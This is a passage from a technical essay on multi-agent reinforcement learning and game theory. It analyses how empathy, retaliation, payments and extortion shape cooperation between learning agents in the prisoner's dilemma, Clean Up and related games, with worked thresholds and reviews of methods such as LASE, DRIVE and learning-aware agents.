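| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO learners | Frozen RQA with PPO | Learning RQA with PPO |
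|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the players' combined payoff is only 4 when one exploits the other. A combined payoff of 5.99 therefore means that both cooperated in more than 99% of rounds. The result for the learning version is less certain in the traveler's dilemma, because its range overlaps with that of two PPO learners.

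The learning version is the more impressive of the two, because the PPO learner learned to cooperate with an agent that was itself learning rather than with an experienced teacher. But RQA had a large advantage over the paired learners in Lerer and Peysakhovich's appendix. It had a built-in rule for when to retaliate and when to forgive, so it had to learn only how to cooperate and how to punish.

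Retaliation was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up in which a player can zap the other out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14 ± 5, compared with 18 ± 5 for PPO and the purely cooperative RQA agent, and 16 ± 2 for PPO and the switching agent. With only five runs per pairing, these ranges overlap too much to rank the pairings, but there is no sign that switching improved on plain cooperation, as it clearly did in the prisoner's dilemma.

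The switching agent punished mainly by zapping. Attempted zaps during training totaled about 11,000 when two cooperative RQA agents played each other and about 60,000 when the switching agent played PPO. PPO cleaned somewhat more waste with the switching agent than with the cooperative one (189 units against 160), but these ranges also overlap. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is coordination. Zapping also directly hurts the punisher here, because a player that is out of action can't clean, and the punisher needs clean water as much as its target does.

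### What concern adds to retaliation

The table below groups a self-interested learner's partners in prisoner's dilemmas and Coins by whether they cared about the learner's payoff and whether they retaliated.

| Partner | Concern for the learner's payoff | Retaliates | What the learner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian learner (Tennant and colleagues) | fixed, e = 1 | no | defected in every run |
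| Cooperative teacher (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | fixed, e = 1 | no | learned to exploit it |
| RQA without switching | fixed | no | exploited it, 3.7 to 0.7 |
| Tit-for-tat (Sandholm and Crites) | none | yes | learned the best reply |
| Reciprocating imitator | none | yes | cooperated more |
| Reciprocator (Zhou and colleagues) | depends on the learner's conduct | yes | cooperated |
| amTFT | e = 1 while cooperating | yes | cooperated |
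| RQA with switching | positive, then negative | yes | cooperated |
| AEL | depends on how similar payoffs are | yes, slowly | cooperated after a long time |

The learner exploited all three partners that never retaliated, however much they cared about the learner. Tit-for-tat and the imitators had no concern for it but gave it a reason to cooperate. These experiments used different games and algorithms, so the table is not a controlled comparison. The RQA experiment comes close to one because it added retaliation while keeping the game, the opponent and the cooperative policy the same. After this change, PPO cooperated with its partner instead of exploiting it.

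Nobody has run the reverse test, which would keep RQA's switching rule and remove its concern. I expect that removing the concern would make no difference to PPO in the prisoner's dilemma. RQA's two policies there amount to cooperating and defecting, so a script that cooperated and defected whenever RQA does would give PPO the same incentives.

Concern matters more when the agent doesn't already know how to cooperate. In Coins, selfish training produced agents that took every coin, and Lerer and Peysakhovich obtained a cooperative policy only by training on the sum of both players' rewards. Without such a policy, amTFT could not have rewarded a partner for cooperating. Imitation can partly replace concern here, but the imitator's partner must first discover cooperation by chance.

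Concern can also stop an agent from exploiting a partner that has learned to cooperate. The Reciprocator's cycles begin when its reason to reciprocate fades and it pursues its own payoff instead. When AEL's scripted partner became cooperative, AEL accepted a payoff of 3 instead of 5. Retaliation alone would not lead it to do this.

The learner does not come to care about its partner. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, selfish learners became cooperative among reciprocators but went back to free-riding when training continued without them.

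## Paying a self-interested partner to cooperate

Besides retaliating to make defection less rewarding, an empathic agent can give its partner part of its own payoff whenever the partner cooperates. This suits simple learners because the transfer arrives in the same round as the cooperation, so even a Q-learner without memory credits it to cooperating, whereas tit-for-tat's punishment comes one round after the defection.

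### How large the payment has to be

Suppose the empathic agent always cooperates and pays its partner an amount b in every round in which the partner cooperates too. The partner gets R + b for cooperating and T for defecting, so cooperation is a best reply only if

b ≥ T − R.

The payer keeps R − b, which is at most 2R − T. Mutual defection would have given it P, so the arrangement leaves it better off only if

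2R > T + P.

| T, R, P, S | Smallest payment (T − R) | Payer keeps | Partner gets | Each gets from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

With the standard payoffs, a payment of exactly 2 leaves the payer no better off than under mutual defection, and the partner takes the whole gain from cooperation. That payment only makes the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and any extra to make it prefer cooperation leaves the payer slightly worse off than if both had defected. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, both can gain.

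A payer that cares about its partner will accept worse terms. It prefers the arrangement to mutual defection when (2R − T) + eT > P + eP, which means

e > (T + P − 2R)/(T − P).

For the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is zero, so any concern at all is enough. For payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the right-hand side is 1/3.

For an agent with strong fixed empathy, the alternative to paying is being exploited, not mutual defection, because a selfish partner would defect while the agent cooperates and leave it with S. Paying T − R for cooperation gives the partner the same T it would get by defecting and leaves the agent with 2R − T. This is more than S whenever 2R > T + S, which is part of the usual definition of the repeated game. With the standard payoffs, the agent would earn 1 a round instead of 0.

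Paying the partner gives the payer no extra reason to cooperate. The payer owes b for the partner's cooperation whichever move it makes itself, so it still gains T − R by defecting, and it needs the same empathy weight to resist as it would without payments. A selfish payer could pay a little over 1, defect every time and earn almost 4. The partner would accept this, because 0 plus the payment is slightly better than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. If both agents promise to pay each other, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and each keeps R. But each agent must keep its promise even in rounds when it defects.

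Some agents pay their partner a fraction w of their reward instead of a set amount. The partner's reward is then its own payoff plus w times the payer's, which is the formula for empathy with e = w. A selfish partner paid this way behaves as if it cared about the payer, and it cooperates with a cooperator once w reaches the cooperator threshold. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is two thirds, so the payer gives away two thirds of its reward of 3, which is again 2.

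### The rotten kid theorem

An altruist who is rich enough may not need to set a price for cooperation. Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, made this argument about families and called it the rotten kid theorem. Suppose a selfish child can do something that lowers its own income by 2 and raises its sibling's by 3, making the family richer by 1. A head of the family who supports both children and wants each to share in any gain will shift money from the sibling to the child until the child is better off than before, so the child will do it despite being selfish. Becker held that even an envious child would do so, and he extended the argument to charitable people and those they support.

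Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, sets out premises under which the argument is a proof:

- There is a single consumption good, and each child cares only about how much of it that child gets.
- The head values everyone's consumption and gives everyone more when the family's total income rises.
- The head is rich enough to give something to every child, whatever the children do.
- The children act first, knowing that the head will distribute money afterwards.

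The proof works backwards. Once the children have acted, the family has some total income m, and the head chooses how much each member consumes. Each child's share rises with m. It depends only on m, because the head adjusts the gift to compensate for what the child earned personally. So a selfish child does best by making m as large as possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem depends on the head's wealth. Suppose the payoffs are standard and the head cooperates, has 10 units from elsewhere and likes to even things out. If the partner cooperates, the head has 13 and the partner 3, so the head gives 5 and both end up with 8. If the partner defects, the head has 10 and the partner 5, so the head gives 2.5 and both end up with 7.5. The selfish partner therefore cooperates. Without the extra 10, the head has nothing to give after a defection, so the partner keeps its 5 and the theorem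 fails.

The head's concern also has to weaken as the partner gets richer, because a constant empathy weight would not even out what the two have. An agent with a weight below 1 would always rather keep a unit than give it away, and one with a weight above 1 would give away everything it had.

### When selfish beneficiaries don't act for the joint good

Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed by counterexample that the theorem needs an assumption called transferable utility. Roughly, the head must be able to move wellbeing between family members at a rate that none of them can influence. In its most general form, each child's utility must be

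A(a) × xᵢ + Bᵢ(a),

where xᵢ is the money child i spends and a stands for everything the family members do. Their activities can affect how much a unit of money is worth (A), but by the same factor for everyone. Each child can also have likes and dislikes of its own (Bᵢ).

The theorem fails when a child can change how much money is worth to that child specifically. For example, if people enjoy money more when they have free time to spend it, a child can take too much leisure so that the head's gifts do it more good. The head then gives it more, and the child ends up better off even though the family earns less. Bergstrom also lists failures that other economists found when people choose between spending now and later, or face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move house. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that the theorem still holds under a somewhat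 weaker condition, provided that the head also treats the children's utilities as substitutes.

The best-known counterargument is the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the prospect of help discourages people from helping themselves. Buchanan (2025), in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, first published in 1975, distinguishes a passive version from an active one. In the passive version, the Samaritan's payoff depends only on how much it gives, while in the active version the payoff also depends on whether the recipient works.

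In a small example, a Samaritan has 10 units and gives until the recipient has 5, because beyond that it values keeping a unit more than the good the unit would do. The recipient could earn 4 by working, but the gift would then fall from 5 to 1, leaving it with 5 either way. So the recipient doesn't work, and the Samaritan gives 5 instead of 1. If the Samaritan had given 1 at the start and refused to add to it, the recipient would have had 1 without working or 5 with working, and would probably have worked.

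So the Samaritan should give before the recipient acts, and Becker's household head should give afterwards. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs. Rotten Kid*, worked out when each piece of advice is right. An altruist can get its preferred outcome by moving first only if the selfish agent's action affects, at the margin, only the selfish agent. It can get that outcome by moving last only if the selfish agent can't change how much the altruist must give up to raise the selfish agent's payoff by a given amount.

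In a social dilemma, the partner's choice always affects the altruist, so an unconditional gift in advance changes nothing. A self-interested partner keeps the gift and defects. The altruist has to pay after seeing the partner's move, and the payment has to depend on cooperation rather than need. If it depended on need, the partner would gain by making itself needy.

Strong concern makes that harder. In the example, a Samaritan who has given 1 and sees the recipient idle still wants to bring it up to 5. Buchanan's remedy is strategic courage, the willingness to withhold help even when it hurts to do so. In the model in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage.

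### LASE: paying for more than it expected

The agent that Kong and colleagues introduced in 2024, called LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy), pays according to what its partner did and ignores what its partner lacks. At every step it gives each partner a fraction of its own reward,

w = [Q(what everyone did) − average Q over the partner's possible moves] / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)].

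Here Q is LASE's estimate of its own future reward, N is the number of agents, and the highest and lowest Q are taken over the partner's possible moves, with the other agents' moves fixed. The average weights each move by the probability LASE assigned to it. The numerator therefore measures how much better the partner's actual move was for LASE than this average. If the result is negative, LASE gives nothing.

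LASE uses two networks to form its expectation. One converts its own view of the game into a guess at what the partner sees, and the other predicts the partner's move from that guess. When Kong and colleagues replaced this prediction with an assumption that all moves were equally likely, the agents still did fairly well but gave away more. In Clean Up, the average gift weight rose from 0.346 to 0.457.

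With only two moves, the formula simplifies to w = 1 − q when the partner cooperates, where q is the probability LASE had assigned to that move. The partner receives 70% of LASE's reward for that round if q was 30%, and nothing if q was 100%.

This probably explains why two LASE agents didn't reach full cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2, each learned to cooperate with a probability of about 0.93, while A2C agents ended up in mutual defection. When both LASE agents cooperate, they exchange equal gifts, so each keeps 1. When one exploits the other, it still gives its partner a gift for cooperating, so it keeps 1.2q. This equals 1 at q = 5/6, and above that, defecting gives a higher reward. The calculation covers only one round and assumes accurate predictions, so it can't be expected to give exactly 0.93, but it shows that the incentive to cooperate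 weakens as cooperation becomes routine.

A selfish partner that gives nothing back is harder to keep cooperating. In the same game, it cooperates only if LASE's gift covers the 0.2 temptation to defect, and the gift is large enough only if LASE expects cooperation at most 80% of the time. With the standard payoffs, the limit would be one third. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness causes the Reciprocator's cycles of cooperation and exploitation.

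LASE is less empathic in this respect than its name suggests, because its objective is the reward it has left after giving, plus the gifts it receives. The partner's payoff doesn't count for its own sake, so e is 0. Kong and colleagues use "empathy" to mean adjusting gifts to an inferred relationship.

### One paying agent among three selfish ones

Kong and colleagues used a four-player version of Clean Up on an eight-by-eight grid, where agents remove waste by walking onto it and cannot fire beams. In the run that the paper shows in detail with four LASE agents, one agent did all the cleaning. It collected no apples, but the other three gave it more than they gave each other, which narrowed the gap in rewards. The LASE group scored about 0.80 on an equality scale where 1 means that everyone earns the same.

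Four agents trained on the group's total reward collected more overall but scored only about 0.50, because two of them got nothing. But LASE did better than group-reward agents in a stag hunt on a grid, where an agent left the game after its first catch and lost its share of anything the others caught later. The group-reward agents put off hunting for so long that they often missed the stags.

LASE also distinguished between partners. In Clean Up, it played with three scripted agents: one that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that moved at random. It favoured the cleaner and withheld gifts from the agent that only took apples.

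In the experiment most relevant to self-interested partners, Kong and colleagues put one LASE agent in a group with three A2C learners. A group of four A2C learners earned almost nothing. With LASE in the group, its gifts led one of the A2C learners to start cleaning, while LASE and the other two gathered apples. When an agent trained on the group's total reward took LASE's place, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning itself and collected no apples, instead of getting a selfish learner to clean.

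LASE's gifts didn't change every learner's behavior. The two learners that stayed in the orchard also benefited from the apples those gifts had made possible, so part of the benefit went to free-riders. LASE can also give only from what it earns. A lone agent that has to clean before any apples grow has nothing to share at first, so a partner must happen to clean some waste before LASE can reward it.

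These gifts are also easier to give than most real ones. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that in research on gifting, a gift is a number added to the recipient's reward, not a resource the recipient needs for its task. An A2C learner can't refuse this number or fail to value it. Kong and colleagues ask what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

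### Incentives when rewards change

LASE computes its gifts from a formula. With LIO (Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents), a method from 2020, an agent instead learns which incentives to offer by tracking how they alter what the recipients learn. Unlike the calculations above, LIO doesn't deduct the incentives from the giver's own reward. It did poorly in all four of the larger games that Kong and colleagues tried.

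A learned or hand-picked incentive can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by ten leaves the game strategically the same but raises the smallest sufficient payment from 2 to 20. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods under such changes in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*.

One of them, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), has agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. Mutual cooperation becomes worth R + 2x to each player, exploiting a cooperator T − x and being exploited S + x. Cooperation is then the best reply to either move when

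x ≥ (T − R)/3 and x ≥ P − S.

The first condition is only a third of T − R because the tokens raise the value of cooperation as well as lowering the value of defection, and sending them doesn't reduce the sender's reward. In the game that Altmann and colleagues used, with T, R, P and S at 0, −1, −2 and −3, the token has to be worth at least 1, which is the value they gave it. When they multiplied all the rewards by 10 or more, the token was far too small and cooperation broke down. But MATE also did worse when they shrank the rewards and the token was more than large enough, perhaps because a token much larger than the game's rewards makes it harder for the agents to learn from those rewards.

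Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), which has no fixed incentive value that could be set wrongly. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the reward it received in the message, and both agents adjust their rewards by that difference. If two agents earn the same amount, they exchange nothing. If one has been exploiting the other, the exploiter's payoff changes from T to S and the victim's from S to T. With the standard payoffs, defecting on a cooperator now earns 0 and cooperating with a defector earns 5, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change this.

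The results over 20 runs per experiment support this. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE both did well in Coins and in a twelve-player harvesting game. When rewards grew, shrank or jumped, cooperation under DRIVE was almost unaffected, dipping only briefly when the rewards passed close to zero. LIO withstood the changes in four-player Coins but deteriorated in the other games.

Altmann and colleagues didn't test LASE. Its gifts are shares of its reward, so they would scale with the payoffs. But they would fail in a game like the one above, where mutual cooperation earns −1, because LASE would give a cooperator a share of its own loss.

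DRIVE works so well partly because the defector hands over T − S, the full difference between its payoff and its victim's, which amounts to a fine. A self-interested learner that takes part in the exchange will learn to avoid the fine, but one that could opt out would keep its payoff of 5. Altmann and colleagues assume that agents follow the protocol truthfully, and they acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. An agent that rewards its partner out of its own payoff doesn't need the partner to accept a fine, so the amount the partner requires to cooperate matters much more to it.

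## When a rational strategist cooperates and when it exploits

A rational strategist cooperates only when its partner's responses make cooperation the most profitable plan. Unlike a Q-learner, it doesn't have to discover the benefits of cooperation by chance, and it can link a defection to its punishment even when the punishment is delayed. But it will also find any weakness in its partner's strategy that it can exploit.

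### When the strategist moves first

If the players meet once and choose simultaneously, the strategist defects, whatever it knows about its partner. If the strategist instead moves first and the partner sees the move before replying, the partner can follow any of four rules, which give the strategist these payoffs in the standard game.

| Partner's reply to cooperation | Partner's reply to defection | Strategist gets by cooperating | Strategist gets by defecting |
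|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 3 | 1 |
| defects | cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| defects | defects | 0 | 1 |

The strategist cooperates only if the partner answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. This holds in every prisoner's dilemma, because it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

The thresholds for fixed empathy showed that no weight produces that rule with the standard payoffs, so the strategist defects whatever its partner's weight is.

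With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a partner with a weight from 1/3 up to 1 follows the rule. The strategist then earns 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates. Above 1, the partner cooperates even with a defector, so the strategist defects and earns 4. More concern can therefore leave the partner worse off, since it earns 3 at a weight of 0.9 but nothing at 1.1.

AEL's adaptive weight does better with the standard payoffs. When only the current round counts, the weight turns the game into a stag hunt, so AEL follows the rule that makes a strategist cooperate. The same is true in any game where 2R > T + S. AEL doesn't need the high confidence here that it needs in simultaneous play, because it has already seen the strategist's move.

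This calculation assumes that AEL picks the reply with the higher utility. AEL actually picks the action with the higher optimistic score, which depends on its experience so far. Chen and Wang also tested AEL only in simultaneous play.

### How much the strategist has to value the future

In simultaneous play, the partner can respond only in later rounds, so the strategist's choice depends on its discount factor γ. Against a partner that retaliates forever after one defection, the strategist compares R in every round with T now and P afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

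R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which means γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, that is 1/2.

A strategist needs more patience to cooperate with tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat forgives. Defecting once and then winning the partner back is profitable until γ reaches 2/3, as with the Q-learner that remembers the last round. Below that, the strategist can keep repeating the cycle. At γ = 0.6, for example, permanent cooperation is worth 7.5 and permanent defection 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.8.

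Against tit-for-tat, alternating beats permanent defection once γ exceeds (P − S)/(T − P), which is 1/4 in the standard game. A strategist therefore always defects when γ is below 1/4, alternates when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and cooperates when it is above 2/3. The empathy weight e has the same two thresholds.

A partner could also defect for a set number of rounds K and then return to cooperation, whatever the strategist does in the meantime. The strategist defects during the punishment too, so it loses R − P in each of those rounds. One defection doesn't pay if

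T − R ≤ (R − P)(γ + γ² + … + γ^K).

With the standard payoffs, the sum in brackets has to reach 1.

| Partner's response to a defection | Smallest γ at which the strategist cooperates |
|---|---|
| defects forever | 0.50 |
| defects for 3 rounds | 0.54 |
| defects for 2 rounds | 0.62 |
| copies the strategist's last move | 0.67 |
| defects for 1 round | none below 1 |

Tit-for-tat deters defection where a fixed one-round punishment fails, even though it also retaliates for only one round if the strategist returns to cooperation at once. To restore cooperation with tit-for-tat, the strategist must cooperate during the retaliation and earn 0, whereas it can defect during a fixed punishment and earn 1.

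### A planner that looks two rounds ahead

Albarracin and colleagues paired a mildly empathic planner (λ = 0.3) with tit-for-tat. Over 10 runs of 60 rounds, looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised the planner's cooperation rate from 47.0% to 94.7% and its payoff from about 2.4 to about 2.9 a round.

The lower cooperation rate follows from the thresholds. At λ = 0.3, a short-sighted agent cooperates about 12% of the time when it expects cooperation and about 88% of the time when it expects defection. Against a partner that copies it, such an agent mostly alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it cooperates about half the time.

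Planning two rounds ahead changes the agent's choice. Suppose tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, and the agent's weighted payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 3.5 for exploiting, 1.5 for being exploited and 1 for mutual defection. The best plan that starts with cooperation is to cooperate and then defect, for a total of 6.5, while the best plan that starts with defection is to defect and then cooperate, for a total of 5. The agent therefore cooperates. It never carries out the planned defection, because in the next round it makes a new two-round plan that also starts with cooperation.

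This planner is partly empathic, so its behaviour can't show that a purely selfish planner would cooperate. Repeating the calculation at λ = 0 suggests that it would, because cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while the best plan that starts with defection earns 5 + 1 = 6. But the calculation assumes the planner already knows that tit-for-tat reciprocates. A selfish agent that starts by defecting sees only defection in return and may never gather the evidence that would change its plan.

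Foresight also helps only if the partner responds to what the agent does. Albarracin and colleagues measured how much the agent's last move changed its prediction of the partner's next one. Cooperating instead of defecting raised the predicted chance that the partner would cooperate by about 0.99 with tit-for-tat and by no more than 0.08 with the other scripted partners. When the partner was a short-sighted agent with the same fixed λ of 0.4, looking three rounds ahead instead of one lowered mutual cooperation from 52.9% to 46.1%. A planner has little reason to cooperate for later benefit when its partner's concern doesn't depend on how the planner behaves.

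### Exploiting slow retaliation

The discount factors above assume that the partner retaliates in the very next round. Suppose instead that it lets k rounds of defection pass before it starts to defect, and that it then needs m rounds of cooperation before it trusts the strategist again. The strategist can defect for k rounds at T each, cooperate for m rounds at S each, and start over. If it is very patient, it prefers this cycle to steady cooperation when

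(kT + mS)/(k + m) > R, which means k/m > (R − S)/(T − R).

With the standard payoffs, the strategist cycles when k exceeds 1.5m. Tit-for-tat has k = m = 1, so the cycle earns only 2.5 a round and the strategist prefers to cooperate. With k = 2 and m = 1, the cycle earns 3.33. The partner then gets 1.67, which is more than the 1 it would get from permanent defection, so a partner that compared only those two outcomes would keep trusting. A less patient strategist exploits even shorter delays, because the gains in each cycle come before the losses.

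The strategist does even better if the partner counts only consecutive defections. It can defect k − 1 times, cooperate once to reset the count, and never face retaliation. With k = 2, this earns 4 a round on average. The partner can prevent this by keeping a running total of defections that one cooperative round doesn't reset.

AEL may be open to the same kind of cycle, because its slower withdrawal of cooperation suggests that k is larger than m. But Chen and Wang's results don't show whether k is more than 1.5 times m, and AEL might respond differently to a second betrayal. Its average payoff from cooperating would be lower by then, though its optimistic score would still reflect its best past result. That a strategist could exploit AEL is therefore a conjecture. A simple test would be to pair AEL with a scripted partner that defects until AEL retaliates, cooperates until AEL relents,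 and repeats. An average payoff above 3 for that partner would confirm the conjecture.

### Known endings and doubts about the partner

If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, because no round follows. Two strategists who know each other to be strategists therefore both defect in the last round. Nothing either does in the round before can change that, so they defect then as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

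The argument fails if the partner is a known conditional cooperator. Against tit-for-tat, a patient strategist who knows when the game ends cooperates until the last round, then defects. Defecting in both of the last two rounds would earn 5 + 1, less than the 3 + 5 from cooperating and then defecting.

Even a small chance of meeting a conditional cooperator can be enough. Suppose N rounds remain, and the strategist thinks that with probability q its partner cooperates until someone defects on it and defects forever after. Otherwise the partner is another strategist. If the strategist defects now, it gives itself away, and both defect from then on. It earns at most 5 + (N − 1). If it cooperates until its partner defects, it earns 3N from the conditional cooperator. From the other strategist it earns at least N − 1, since the worst case is one round at 0 followed by mutual defection. Cooperating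 is certainly better when

3qN + (1 − q)(N − 1) > N + 4, which means N > (5 − q)/(2q).

At q = 0.1, the right-hand side is 24.5, so the strategist cooperates while at least 25 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10% chance is enough to sustain cooperation for at least the first 976.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) makes this argument with tit-for-tat as the conditional cooperator. In the model, a strategist imitates tit-for-tat to protect its reputation, and the number of rounds with defection stays below the same limit however long the game is. Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the idea on people by varying the chance that a participant's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat. Their results supported the reputation argument, although some participants also seemed to cooperate out of altruism.

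The argument depends on what the strategist suspects about its partner. If it suspects that the partner is a conditional cooperator, it has a reason to cooperate, but if it suspects that the partner has strong fixed empathy, it has a reason to test this by defecting, because such a partner would go on cooperating.

### Extortion

A strategist can also adopt a rule of its own and let the partner adapt to it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*, found rules that look only at the last round and still fix how the two players share the gains from cooperation. An extortion rule guarantees that

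strategist's average − P = χ × (partner's average − P),

where χ is a number above 1 that the strategist chooses. At χ = 3, the strategist gets three quarters of everything the pair earns above mutual defection.

With the standard payoffs, the strategist subtracts 1 from each player's payoff after every round, then subtracts three times its partner's result from its own. It divides the difference by 26 and adds this to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected. The sum is its probability of cooperating in the next round.

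| Strategist's move, partner's move | Own payoff above 1 | Partner's payoff above 1 | Own minus 3 × partner's | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates, cooperates | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| cooperates, defects | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| defects, cooperates | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| defects, defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the strategist's switches into and out of cooperation must balance, so the average change in its cooperation is zero. The rule makes the expected change proportional to the numbers in the fourth column, so their average must also be zero, which gives the three-to-one split.

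The partner can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, and the strategist gains three units for each unit the partner gains. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.91 a round, while the strategist earns 3.73. A self-interested learner that explores enough will find full cooperation, because no response to the rule can earn more than 1.91.

Extortion works only on a partner that gives in. Suppose an extortioner tries to gain three times as much as its partner above the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run averages equal, so neither gains anything and both average 1. A strategist that knows it faces tit-for-tat therefore cooperates openly and earns 3. Extortion isn't worthwhile against a partner with strong fixed empathy either, because plain defection earns 5. The natural target is an agent that cares about its own payoff and adapts to raise it.

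### Steering a learner

Many standard learners are no-regret learners, which means that their average regret (in the ordinary sense, with the partner's moves held fixed) shrinks to zero over a long game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategist cannot get such a learner to keep cooperating if the learner decides afresh every round. The learner earns at least 1 less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to its total regret. To keep its average regret near zero, it must almost stop cooperating, which leaves the strategist with about 1 a round.

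Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied what a strategist can gain in other games. They compared its average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the payoff it would get by publicly committing to the best possible mixture of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. They proved that a strategist can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is dominated (never better than some alternative). If the learner has only two actions, the strategist can't get more than the Stackelberg value.

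Cooperation is dominated in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so the guarantee applies only if the learner acts in long blocks, as Arora and colleagues recommend. Suppose that in each block the strategist either copies the learner or defects throughout. Ignoring the first round of each block, the average payoffs are as follows:

| Strategist's rule for the block | Learner cooperates (strategist, learner) | Learner defects (strategist, learner) |
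|---|---|---|
| copies the learner | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| always defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither of the learner's actions is dominated now. If the strategist copies the learner in slightly more than a third of the blocks, chosen at random, cooperation earns the learner slightly more than 1 and defection earns it exactly 1. The learner comes to cooperate, and the strategist's average approaches 4.33. Long blocks let a learner discover reciprocity, but they also let a strategist teach it to cooperate for barely more than it would earn by defecting.

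Learners with three or more actions can be even worse off. Deng and colleagues examined mean-based learners, which nearly always play the action that has earned the most in total so far. Several popular algorithms work this way. In their example, the strategist chooses Top or Bottom and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right.

| | Left (strategist, learner) | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
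| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist wants the payoff of 2 it gets when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it committed to Bottom, the learner would choose Mid. Its best commitment is an even mixture of Top and Bottom, which earns it 0. It can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, while the total it would have earned from Mid falls far below zero. When the strategist switches to Bottom, Left's total soon falls below zero too, but Mid's takes the entire second half to recover. In the meantime Right looks best to the learner, and the strategist collects 2 a round, for an average of 1 over the whole game.

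A learner can protect itself by avoiding swap regret, a stricter standard. For each action, it checks whether it should have played something else in the rounds where it chose that action. Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist can't get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner. But in the block game the Stackelberg value is already 4.33, so this protection wouldn't give the learner a fair share.

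Finding the best way to steer a learner may also be difficult. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best strategy against mean-based learners. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how hard this is, using a reduction from Independent Set, a graph problem for which nobody knows an efficient method.

### When two extorters meet

If two players both use the fixed extortion rule with χ = 3, each demands three times the other's share of the gain, and both end up with a payoff of 1. The outcome can be very different if they keep learning.

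*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes training agents that take into account how their partners learn. A naive learner in the experiments updates its policy after every batch of games and ignores that its partner is changing too. A learning-aware agent sees a series of games, including its partner's updates between them, and learns to maximise its total reward over the series. Both types optimise only their own payoffs.

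In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the learning-aware agent learned to extort naive learners, even when it started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues then paired two agents that had learned extortion, and both became cooperative as they continued to train. Under an extortion rule, the partner gets a higher payoff by cooperating more, so each agent had an incentive to cooperate, and neither had a naive learner to exploit.

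Learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other only when they trained with both naive and learning-aware partners. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because no agent saw another one learn, so none discovered that its own behaviour could lead others to cooperate.

Learning-aware agents still exploited naive partners. In experiments with sampled games, they first got these partners to cooperate and then took advantage of them towards the end of the series, much as a strategist would if it knew when the series would end. In a two-player version of Clean Up, they got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. Those partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by competing methods, because the water was cleaner and the players zapped each other less.

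In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got a similar result without separate naive and learning-aware agents. They trained sequence models, neural networks that choose each move based on the whole game so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple scripted partner with random settings. The agents weren't told which partner they had, so to do well they had to work out the partner's rule during the 100 rounds and adapt to it.

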